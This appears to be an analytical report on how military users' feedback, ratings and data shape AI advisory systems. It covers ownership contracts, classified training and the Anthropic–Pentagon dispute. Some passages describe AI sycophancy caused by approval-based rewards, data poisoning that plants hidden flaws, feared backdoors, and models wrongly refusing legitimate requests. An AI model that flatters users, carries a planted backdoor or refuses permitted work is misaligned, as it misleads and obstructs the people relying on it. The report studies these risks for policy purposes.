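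The trainees made enough mistakes that the labels could have helped them. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, they imply about 93 percent correct decisions with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera in the clearer footage. The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the labels.

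These results do not rule out automation bias in a real operations room. Nobody in the experiments had spent months using a system that was nearly always right, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Evidence from military operations is disputed. Responsible Statecraft, an outlet critical of US military policy, cites a +972 Magazine report that Israeli officers approved AI-generated targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such fast approvals were probably incorrect, and cite a later Washington Post investigation.

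Distrust contaminates a log in the opposite way, by adding real launchers labelled 0. Asking analysts why they rejected a detection would help here too, if the choices included "I don't trust the score" and "a strike here would kill too many people". If analysts reject 5 percent of 300 detections and each reason takes ten seconds, this adds two and a half minutes per shift. But a tired analyst may learn to click "accept" to avoid the question, and the log would then miss some of the few errors that people catch. Also asking for reasons after a random sample of acceptances would weaken that incentive, and fifteen of those would take another two and a half minutes.

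### The gap in research on language models

No published experiment appears to have measured how much military users over-rely on language models. In the aircraft experiments, the adviser was described as an algorithm, and its answer was either "friend" or "enemy". Military Strategy Magazine reports trials of language models with theatre army staff officers at the US Army War College, but they concerned the models' own weaknesses, such as unreliable calculation and poor reasoning about geography.

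The evidence on how people rely on language models comes from civilians. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier reviews which found that people skip independent checks more often when their attention is stretched. It adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its answers more believable. This complicates the Israeli finding that more detail reduced aversion. More detail improves the training data only if it helps officers tell good advice from bad. If it just makes them accept more advice of every kind, the log will contain more acceptances of bad advice. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* mentions more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging, but a language model can write persuasive detail for a false claim.

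The Pentagon may not know how the people who use its AI tools behave. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how the tools affect them. A former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy the models might be the reason.

### Random mistakes and shared preferences

Errors do different amounts of damage depending on whether they point the same way. In the earlier example of preference training, 100 officers compared two summaries and 80 chose A, which gave a reward gap of 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a fifth of the officers, chosen at random, click the wrong button. A loses 16 of its 80 votes and gains 4 of B's 20, so the count becomes 68 to 32:

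ln(68/32) ≈ 0.75

The gap is about half its former size, but A still wins. Random errors can't reverse the result on average unless more than half of the officers make them. Developers can estimate the error rate by showing officers the same pair twice. If they know a fifth of the clicks are wrong, they can recover the original split, because (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.8.

Now suppose the commander is known to like B, which is more optimistic. Forty of the 80 officers who thought A was better choose B anyway. The count is 40 to 60, and the gap is

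ln(40/60) ≈ −0.41

Training now favours the summary that most officers privately thought worse. Only 31 changed votes are enough to reverse the result. Showing officers the same two summaries again doesn't help, because they will give the same insincere answer both times. Collecting 10,000 choices from the same headquarters would only make the developers more certain of the wrong result.

Apparently no study has measured whether officers in any armed force shade their ratings like this. The nearest evidence is on attitudes, from an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). The survey used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a hypothetical system to find out which ones matter. Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal use, was more precise, left people some control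 and was subject to international oversight. Trust varied with rank only to a limited degree. This is weak evidence about feedback, because a major can trust AI as much as a colonel does and still avoid contradicting the colonel.

Lushenko also argues that military leaders create cultures that affect whether their subordinates adopt AI. As an anecdotal example, Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, as saying, "Chat and I are really close lately". He encouraged his subordinates to use the chatbot for personal decisions. Subordinates might therefore hesitate to give it bad ratings, though nobody has reported this happening.

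The obvious remedy is blind second review, in which a second analyst judges the item without seeing the machine's advice, the first answer, or the name and rank of the person who gave it. At 30 seconds an item, reviewing 300 detections takes two and a half hours, and reviewing a random tenth of them takes 15 minutes.

The gain may be smaller than it sounds. If the second reviewer also catches only a quarter of the errors, independently of the first, about 112 of the original 200 will survive both reviews, and roughly 12 percent of the accepted items will still be wrong. Blinding also doesn't remove a preference that both reviewers share. To detect a shared preference, a force would need some reviewers from another command who don't know what this commander likes. If those reviewers favor a summary 80 to 20 and the local staff rejected it 60 to 40, developers should not train on the local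 staff's choices until someone has explained the difference.

### Fatigue and honest disagreement

Fatigue probably lowers the catch rate, but this too is an inference from civilian research on attention. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or made the aircraft less visible. The experiment tested pressure in a short survey, so it provides little evidence about fatigue late in a long night shift.

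If the catch rate fell from 25 to 10 percent by the end of a shift, rejections would fall from 5 to 2 percent of detections. A developer who charted rejections by the hour could easily conclude that the detector worked better at night. The software can automatically record the time since the start of the shift, so that auditors can sample more acceptances from the last hours. Pressure for results could have the same effect as tiredness, because an analyst who is asked for more targets has a reason to accept detections. The former official who spoke to Defense One said that a force works through its target list after about two weeks of war and then demands more targets.

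Even rested, honest experts disagree, because some images are ambiguous. A high agreement rate can hide this. If two analysts each label 90 percent of objects "launcher" at random, without looking at them, they will agree about 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two analysts say "launcher" and one says "fuel truck", a label of 0.67 for "launcher" preserves some of the doubt.

Developers could label objects more accurately if they knew how accurate each analyst was. Suppose two analysts who are each right 70 percent of the time call an object a launcher, and a third who is right 90 percent of the time calls it a truck. If they make their mistakes independently, and launchers and trucks are equally common, the third analyst's answer favours a truck by 9 to 1, while the other two answers together favour a launcher by (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. The object is then probably a truck.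 Its label should be the probability that it is a launcher, which is 5.4/(5.4 + 9), or about 0.38, rather than the 1 that a majority vote would give it.

Each analyst would have to demonstrate that accuracy on images with known answers. Fifty images at thirty seconds each take 25 minutes. Fifty isn't really enough, because an analyst who gets 45 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. The test images will also be easier than the ones that cause disagreement, since confirmed answers are rarer for hard cases. But a rough measure of accuracy is still a better basis for weighting feedback than rank, as long as senior officers take the test too.

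### Why users reward agreeable answers

Users find answers that agree with them pleasant to read, and those answers require no further work. If a language model contradicts them, they have to check the answer, argue over it or explain it to a superior. Thumbs-up ratings therefore measure comfort as well as usefulness.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, to GPT-4o, the model most users had at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

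In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a blunt answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness makes up 70 percent of the reward and approval the rest, the blunt answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.62. If correctness makes up only 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.64.

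The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first post on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it published no figures on how much each change contributed. But the company had little reason to exaggerate the problem, and its explanation is plausible.

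Headquarters staff have additional reasons to reward agreement. They may be thinking of the commander who will read the draft they are rating, and a draft that supports the existing plan saves them a night's work. The risk that their ratings teach a system to agree is an inference from civilian systems, because no public source shows that military users' ratings are used in preference training.

Feedback is more prone to bias when the rater has seen only part of the evidence. An officer who rates a summary of forty intelligence reports has usually not read the reports. Suppose one summary states that a valley is clear of enemy armour, while another correctly states that three reports conflict on this point. The officer may rate the first higher because it is easier to use, and only someone who opens the reports can tell that it is wrong.

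Suppose 80 percent of the officers who check the reports prefer the honest summary, but only 30 percent of those who don't check prefer it. If one officer in five checks, the honest summary gets 40 percent of the votes (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3). It would tie if two in five checked. The votes for the other summary teach the model to leave out conflicts in the reports, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

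If raters spent two minutes on each of forty reports, every rating would take 80 minutes, so 40 fully checked ratings out of 100 would take about 53 hours. Software could instead direct raters to the reports on which the two summaries differ. If there are three such reports per rating, the same 40 ratings would take four hours. This approach depends on the software finding the right reports, and it would miss any conflict that both summaries omit.

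### Points for filmed strikes

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme gives operators a strong reason to record their successful strikes. Units earn "ePoints" when they submit video of a Russian soldier they have killed or incapacitated, or of equipment they have destroyed. They can spend the points on drones and other equipment in Brave1 Market, an online government marketplace. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency behind the scheme: "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Each claim needs at least two supporting videos.

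The incentive operates on a large scale. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes thousands of images arriving every day. *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that more than 400 units have joined the updated scheme and used points to order more than 500,000 drones. *War Games* (Shuster, 2025) relays a report that the programme doubled drone units' kill count. Some of that increase could be due to better filming, since units get no points for kills they don't record on video.

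Such footage has an advantage over a click as training data, because reviewers have confirmed what happened from more than one video. Ukraine also shares battlefield data with developers of military AI, but reports on the scheme do not establish whether that data includes its videos. If developers trained on the videos, they would have a very selective picture of the war.

The videos would over-represent success, because crews earn no points for a miss, a flight that finds nothing, or recognising a farmer and turning away. A detector needs examples of that last kind to learn what not to mark. The footage would also over-represent places and weather in which a second camera can capture the strike.

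The points offered for each type of target affect the mix of targets. In spring 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a dead soldier six, according to Euromaidan Press, which cites Politico. By August a tank earned eight points and a drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). At the August rates, a crew that could hit three tanks in the time it takes to find one pilot would still earn slightly more by hunting the pilot. The proportion of tanks in the videos could therefore fall even if the number of tanks at the front stayed the same, and a detector trained on those videos might learn that tanks had become rare. According to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, the ministry extended the scheme in 2026 to snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation, and promised significantly more points for new ways of using technology. Unusual methods will then be overrepresented in the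 videos.

Successful units also get more drones, so they can film more strikes. This resembles the urn in which each discovery adds another ball of the same colour. After a year, a few strong units may have supplied much of the footage, and a model trained on it would learn their terrain, cameras and favourite approach.

Developers can correct part of this by weighting examples from each unit and target type by how common they are at the front, if they have another source for those figures. Weighting cannot restore the missing flights, but the ministry could award a fixed number of points for uploading randomly chosen flights in full, whatever they contain. If a flight lasts twenty minutes, reviewers would need about 17 hours to watch fifty. They would see empty fields, misses, decoys and people the crew chose not to attack. They would also see crews' mistakes, which units may find ways to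 avoid uploading unless commanders promise not to punish them for what the footage shows.

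## Who owns, shares and protects the data

A corrected detection can improve an advisory system only if someone has both a copy and permission to train on it. An armed force may own the image, a contractor may hold the label, and the supplier may control the model, so permission can depend on several contracts.

### Four assets from one correction

When an analyst rejected detection 4471, a fuel truck misidentified as a launcher, the record involved four assets that can have different owners. The last two columns of the table give the likely position in the United States.

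| Asset | In detection 4471 | Likely holder | US government's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The drone frame | The unit or agency that flew the drone | Its own if its own sensor took the frame, otherwise as negotiated |
| Labels and corrections | "Fuel truck", 80 percent confident | The platform or a labelling contractor | As negotiated |
| Usage logs | Time, model version, score, documents on screen | Whoever runs the platform | As negotiated |
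| Derived weights | The weights that changed in training | The supplier | Unsettled unless the contract covers them |

Owning data gives less control over its use than owning a truck does. An armed force can't train on a label it owns if it never received a copy. A supplier with a broad licence can use the same label, without owning it, to improve a product it sells elsewhere.

### What US contracts give the government

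The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which contains the Pentagon's main contract rules, ties the government's rights in technical data and software largely to who paid for development. With "unlimited rights", the government can use and share the material for any purpose. With "government purpose rights", it can use the material only for government purposes, but can let other contractors do the same. If the Pentagon held government purpose rights in 10,000 corrected detections, it could give them to a rival company building the Pentagon's next detector, but that company couldn't use them in a civilian product.

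These rules do not cover everything a model learns from. Bowne and Holte explain in *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data*, an article for Air Force contracting staff, that the DFARS gives the government no rights to datasets as such. They cite a dispute over vendor lists in which the Court of Federal Claims held that "technical data" does not include everything a contractor provides. If a contractor collects the images or its labellers draw the boxes, the Pentagon therefore needs a specially negotiated clause for rights to that data.

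Under a sample clause by Bowne and Holte, the government owns the output, which includes the model's predictions and labels made from government material. The contractor gets a licence to use the material for the job, and an optional bracketed passage also lets it use the material to improve its own products. If a contracting officer leaves that passage in, the contractor can train its commercial detector on the fuel truck correction, even though the government owns the label.

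The clause also makes the contractor keep the data for a period such as three years and deliver it on request in a machine-readable format. This matters because, by the article's estimate, preparing badly organised data can take nearly 80 percent of development time. Few Pentagon contracts contain such terms, according to the article.

The closest thing to a policy on usage logs is the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) quotes the guidance's list of possible programme objectives, which includes using system telemetry (automatic records of how a system runs) and sharing it with other platforms or coalition partners. This objective does not give a programme rights to the logs, so the programme still has to get those rights written into its contract.

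IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that a contractor's carefully written instructions and the government's files enter the model's context window together. A log of the full input would therefore contain the contractor's trade secrets next to the government's classified text, and neither side could hand it over freely. The piece also argues that this mixing breaks down the legal line between the contractor's material and the government's, which seems overstated, since both still exist as separate files elsewhere.

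Many recent AI deals are "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the DFARS, so none of its standard clauses apply unless the parties write them in. Bowne and Holte see an advantage in this because officers can use the sample clauses without higher approval. Officers can also leave the clauses out. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) says that agencies that instead order through a master agreement negotiated by someone else have little authority to change its baseline terms.

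Some of the contracts are now public, with heavy redactions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages on the July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies could receive benchmark datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. In return, they would brief the Pentagon on their models and advise it on AI strategy. The stated hope was "iterative refinement" of the models for tasks such as intelligence analysis. The Intercept reports no clause on who owns a model refined in this way.

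The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* puts a revised version of the DFARS part on patents, data and copyrights into effect until the DFARS itself is updated.

### Who owns a changed weight

Contractors can limit the government's rights in software by showing that they developed it at private expense. Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* warns that this may require them to trace the origin of individual lines of code. A weight, unlike a line of code, can't be marked as paid for by one side or the other. In the toy detector, the supplier's training set the weight for length to 0.5. The analyst's label then moved it by −0.345, to 0.155, so the new value combines both contributions. In a large model, billions of weights mix public text with military corrections in the same way.

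It isn't settled how far rules written for code apply to model weights. The National Law Review lists the ownership of fine-tuned weights among the open questions in defence contracts.

An adapter makes the split easier because it keeps the −0.345 adjustment in a separate file. A contract could give the adapter to the government and leave the base model with the supplier. But an adapter works only with the base model it was trained for. If a rival's detector had a weight of 0.2 for length, adding −0.345 would give −0.145, and length would then count as evidence against a launcher. Any supplier can, however, train on the analyst's label.

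This became a practical question when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September 2026 that all Maven work had moved to other suppliers months earlier. Any adapter trained for Claude would have been useless in the replacement models, but documents, corrections and saved notes could have moved with the users. Michael's published remarks don't cover what was kept.

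The August 2025 guidance shows that the Pentagon knows it has a problem. By Trope's count, it mentions retraining nine times in fifteen pages, and it tells programmes that plan to retrain a model to work out how they will secure rights to the training data, the weights and the documentation. Trope objects that it doesn't specify whether the supplier, the Pentagon or one of the supplier's competitors would do the retraining. Suppliers treat their weights as their most valuable secret, so they may refuse to grant these rights or charge heavily for them. If the Pentagon buys the model as a service, it may never hold the weights.

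Bowne and Holte argue that a model trained on government data is partly a product of government assets, so the government should negotiate unlimited or government purpose rights in it. A supplier could reply that it spent far more on the base model than the government spent on corrections. Each side is right about what it contributed. Most programmes would probably benefit more from a licence to keep running the tuned version after the contract ends, together with copies of the labels and logs, than from formal ownership of the weights.

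The Pentagon has faced this problem before with aircraft. Trope quotes a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Air Force wanted to be able to maintain its C-17 transport planes at its own depots, but had not acquired the rights to the technical data, and some subcontractors declined to provide it. The auditors advised securing such rights early, when the government has the most leverage.

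A simpler clause, proposed for civilian agencies, would let suppliers keep their base models but bar them from training on government data, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). This protects the data well but would suit an armed force less well, because if suppliers may not train a detector on military corrections, it will go on making the same mistakes.

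### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing one unnamed official, that AI companies might train models on classified data. The details below come from The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

A copy of the model would train on the classified data in an accredited data centre. The original would stay outside, so the company's commercial product would learn nothing from that data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before the training began, the Pentagon planned to test how well the models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

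According to summaries of the plan, the government keeps the data. The summaries don't cover who would own the trained copy, whose weights would contain both the supplier's work and the government's secrets. In practice, neither side could use it alone, because the supplier couldn't take it out of the building and the Pentagon would presumably need a licence to run it.

Suppliers have also moved closer to classified work this year. On May 1, AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reported agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX for classified networks. An OpenAI contract amendment of February 27, which The Intercept obtained, allows company engineers to work inside combatant commands and help staff use the system. This puts OpenAI's engineers beside the operators whose responses would be worth training on,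 although helping staff is not itself model training.

By early October there appeared to be no public confirmation that any company had trained a language model on classified data. DefenseScoop's September report calls the new models "military-tuned" but doesn't explain how they were tuned. The term could mean anything from different standing instructions to new weights.

### How a trained model gives away a secret

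In the military, a person's access to information depends on their clearance and on whether their job requires it. A document store can check both before it opens a file, but there is no such check on each fact contained in a model's weights.

Suppose several intelligence reports name a harbour official as an informant. Before training on them, a language model gives his name a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the words "our source in the port is". After several passes over the reports, the probability is 3 in 10. The loss on that word, which is the error that training tries to reduce, has fallen from 9.2 to 1.2, so by that measure the model has improved. A logistics officer who types a similar phrase now has a 30 percent chance of seeing the name, and an 83 percent chance of seeing it at least once in five tries. The numbers are invented, but training does raise probabilities in this way.

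Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, gave a similar warning about the March plan. According to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, he said a model might reveal an operative's name to military users without the right clearance. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* considers a leak to the internet or to the AI companies unlikely, because the Pentagon's systems have no internet connection. Secrets are therefore more likely to leak from one part of the department to another.

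A model could also disclose information that no single document contains. Fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and a request for maps might each be harmless to reveal, but if a model has learned all three, its answers could suggest the date of an operation.

### Separate models, controlled retrieval and filters

One answer is to train a separate model for each group of people with the same access. This works for a few levels, such as one model for secret material and another for top secret. It becomes impractical with compartments, the closed programmes that only named people may know about. If officers can belong to any combination of compartments, five compartments could require up to 31 models, and ten could require up to 1,023. A headquarters could instead train one model per compartment, but then no model would learn connections between compartments, and each would have fewer corrections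 to learn from.

Access-controlled retrieval keeps secrets out of the model's weights. The software searches only the documents that the user may read, and the model can't repeat a report it has never been given. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* cites Brian Raymond, the head of the company Unstructured, who says this lets analysts retrieve only what their job allows. He has an interest in the claim, but the logic is sound as long as the retrieved information stays restricted. For example, if the model saves a summary of a secret report to a shared memory, the summary needs the same restrictions as the report.

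In the same article, Emily Harding, a researcher at CSIS, says that too much data creates a security risk but too little makes the tool less useful.

Filters can remove sensitive names before training or block them in the output, but small failure rates add up. If a filter misses one secret in a hundred and the model produces a hundred answers that each contain a secret, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent, assuming misses are independent. A filter that looks for names will also miss descriptions that identify someone without naming them, such as "the man who runs the east gate".

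For most advisory systems, it makes sense to train skills on material that every user may see and to supply secret facts through retrieval. Both depend on correct classification markings. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage those markings, and in its memo it attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If that AI marked a secret report as unclassified, retrieval would show the report to every user, and developers could train on it without knowing it was secret.

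### The terms on GenAI.mil

OpenAI has stated that data on GenAI.mil does not train its public or commercial models. This addresses the main fear, that an officer's draft might appear in a civilian's chat. The statement doesn't rule out using the data to train a model that is neither public nor commercial, such as a government-only version. It also doesn't cover how long the prompts, ratings and agent instructions stay in the logs, or who may read them.

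The Pentagon must also be able to check such a promise. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, argues that the government's more serious failure is not securing adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys commercial AI. Without an audit, a breach would be very hard to notice, because training on a few thousand extra documents leaves no visible mark on a model.

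The Navy adds its own rule forbidding users to enter personal data on the platform. This protects sailors and their families and keeps their details out of any later training set. But it depends on each user to recognise personal data, even in files such as a spreadsheet of fuel deliveries, which may well list the drivers' names.

None of these terms apply to work people do elsewhere. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official didn't say that any government data went into that account, but a gap that large gives people a constant incentive to move work to a tool with consumer terms.

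### Britain, NATO, Ukraine and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence has standard contract conditions that let either party own the results of the work. DEFCON 703 gives ownership to the ministry, while DEFCON 705 leaves it with the contractor and gives the ministry rights to use the results. The choice is clearer than under the American rules, but neither condition was written with model weights in mind. A model that combines a privately developed base with corrections from military users therefore raises the same difficulty over ownership.

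Within NATO, the country that supplies information generally keeps control over its release. This is easy to respect with documents but harder with trained models. If twelve members contribute images to a shared detector and one later withdraws its permission, the others can delete that member's images, but they would have to retrain the model to remove what it learned from them. An agreement on shared training should therefore specify in advance what happens to the weights when a member withdraws.

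Ukraine shares its battlefield data with allies and companies in exchange for help. In 2026 it set up the Brave1 Dataroom, a controlled environment on Palantir's software where developers can train models on the data. Training there protects the footage better than sending out copies, which can't be recalled. But developers can still sell a detector trained on the footage to other armies long after the war. Ukraine has to settle any share in the result before the training, when its bargaining position is strongest.

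Very little is public about how China handles this data. Its Data Security Law of 2021 leaves rules for military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted one of Meta's open Llama models into a military chatbot called ChatBIT, using about 100,000 military dialogue records. The public accounts don't establish whether those dialogues came from soldiers using an earlier system, which would make this an example of learning from users. With an open model, the supplier has no say in practice over who controls what the system learns, because the army already has the weights.

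### The people in the data

The contracts discussed so far divide rights between governments and companies. The people whose calls, faces and movements make up much of the data are not parties to any of them.

In March 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had built a language model trained on a very large collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The reports relied partly on unnamed sources, and the army declined to answer questions about the model. It was unclear whether the unit had begun using it.

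Such a model needs ordinary conversation to learn how people speak Arabic, so most of the people in the collection will never have been suspected of anything. A mother's call to a doctor becomes training material without her knowledge. If an analyst later asks the model about her family, the answer may include false claims about her.

She is worse off with a trained model than with an archive. An agency that wrongly recorded a call under her name can delete the entry, but it can't remove the call's effect on the model's weights without retraining. Nobody outside the agency can tell that she is in the data. Secrecy has a real justification, since telling people that a service has intercepted their calls would warn the few it is looking for. That is a reason not to notify each person, but it doesn't justify keeping every call forever or training on calls that the service has already found irrelevant.

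*Bytes and Battles*, a 2024 paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that data practices of this kind get less attention than weapons do. Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, who wrote it, are researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and want the debate on responsible military AI to include the governance of data. An armed force could start with measures that reveal nothing to an enemy. It could set a deadline for deleting unused intercepts, exclude calls with doctors and lawyers from training, and give an inspector with a security clearance the power to examine samples and order corrections.

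### Deliberate corruption and provenance

Honest mistakes are common in military data, and an enemy might also add false examples on purpose. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred corrupted documents could plant a narrow flaw in a language model, and that the number required was not noticeably higher for larger models. The flaw was harmless and the models were much smaller than today's best, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a huge training set dilutes every bad example.

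In May 2025, cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track the provenance of their data, control who can reach it, and use digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes it. If the hash of detection 4471 no longer matches, somebody has altered the record. A matching hash proves only that the record is unchanged, so a label that was already false when the hash was first calculated will pass every later check.

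Write permissions deal with that first day. A detector's training set may have a few dozen authorised labellers, whereas anyone who uses a shared memory may be able to add an entry that reaches colleagues within seconds. A unit can let everybody propose entries but require a second person to approve each one. Reviewing 200 proposals a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. A headquarters can spare that time, but a small team in the field probably can't. The small team could instead let unapproved entries affect only their author's answers.

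According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, US law now requires a Pentagon security framework that contractors will have to follow. The framework will cover model weights and the data and methods used to develop them.

Provenance is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose one account supplied 2,000 of the 200,000 labels in a detector's training set, and investigators discover that it has been entering false labels. If every label is stored with the name of the account that made it, reviewers can recheck those 2,000 in about 17 hours, at 30 seconds each. Without the names, they would have to spend about 1,667 hours rechecking all 200,000 or keep using a detector they no longer have reason to trust.

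## Who decides how the model behaves

An armed force can own every correction its analysts make and still be unable to change the model's answers. If a staff officer asks a language model to compare three ways of jamming an enemy radar and it refuses, the cause might be the supplier's training, a filter, a line in the platform's instructions or a setting in the officer's own headquarters. Different organisations may control these, and the refusal looks the same to the officer whatever the cause.

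### The layers and who holds them

The table shows a typical arrangement, inferred from how such products work. Individual contracts differ.

| Layer | What it does | Usual holder | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's training | Forms the model's habits, including refusals | Supplier | New version |
| Filters | Block some requests or answers | Whoever runs the model | New software or a changed setting |
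| Contract terms | Permit or forbid uses | Supplier and ministry jointly | Negotiation |
| Platform instructions | Add text to every request | Platform company or ministry | Edited text |
| Ministry's fine-tuning | Adapts the weights to military work | Ministry, or a supplier working for it | Training run |
| Unit's settings | Choose agents, documents and thresholds | Unit | Minutes of local work |

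A request succeeds only if every technical layer lets it through. If a model's training makes it wrongly refuse 3 percent of legitimate requests, a filter blocks 2 percent of the rest, and the platform's instructions stop 1 percent of what remains, about 6 percent fail in total. A ministry can't count on its own layer to undo the supplier's restrictions. For example, EdgeRunner 20B's military training did not increase the number of sensitive military questions it answered in testing.

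Contract terms, by contrast, bind people and don't change the model's output. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The commercial version combines trained behaviour, safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't affect the answer. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, so an officer who broke the usage policy might get an answer without Anthropic knowing.

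In 2025, by contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this. This was a kind of feedback loop, because a problem that users reported led to a change in the model's behaviour. On a classified network, the supplier can't see refusals, so someone has to report them.

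### The two uses Anthropic refused

The terms for Claude Gov already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

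Of the two, surveillance bears more directly on advisory systems, because software that sorts through Americans' records would still be advising an analyst.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

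Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order.

The Pentagon's best argument is about who answers for military decisions. Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and commanders answer for staying within those limits. If a company adds its own limits, its interpretation of words such as "mass" and "autonomous" can stop a commander from carrying out a lawful order. Requesting an exception would take time that commanders don't have during a missile attack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders told the department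 at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to request one.

Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be beyond what the model does reliably. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that surveillance law was written before software could do what AI now can. A manufacturer can state its product's limits without trying to command the military that uses it, and Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. He also offered to help it move to another supplier.

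The reliability argument is stronger against weapons than against surveillance. A more accurate model would remove much of the objection to weapons, but it would make mass surveillance easier. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance depends more on its values, as the company acknowledged when it said that dropping the limits would contradict them.

### Can a supplier alter a deployed model?

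In his March 2 memorandum giving the reasons for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also raised the possibility of hidden backdoors and of model drift as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic replied through a declaration by its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who said that a deployed model is static and that the company can't access, change or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, he said, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it. This is an interested party's account, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it unrebutted. The government had the systems and could have contradicted him.

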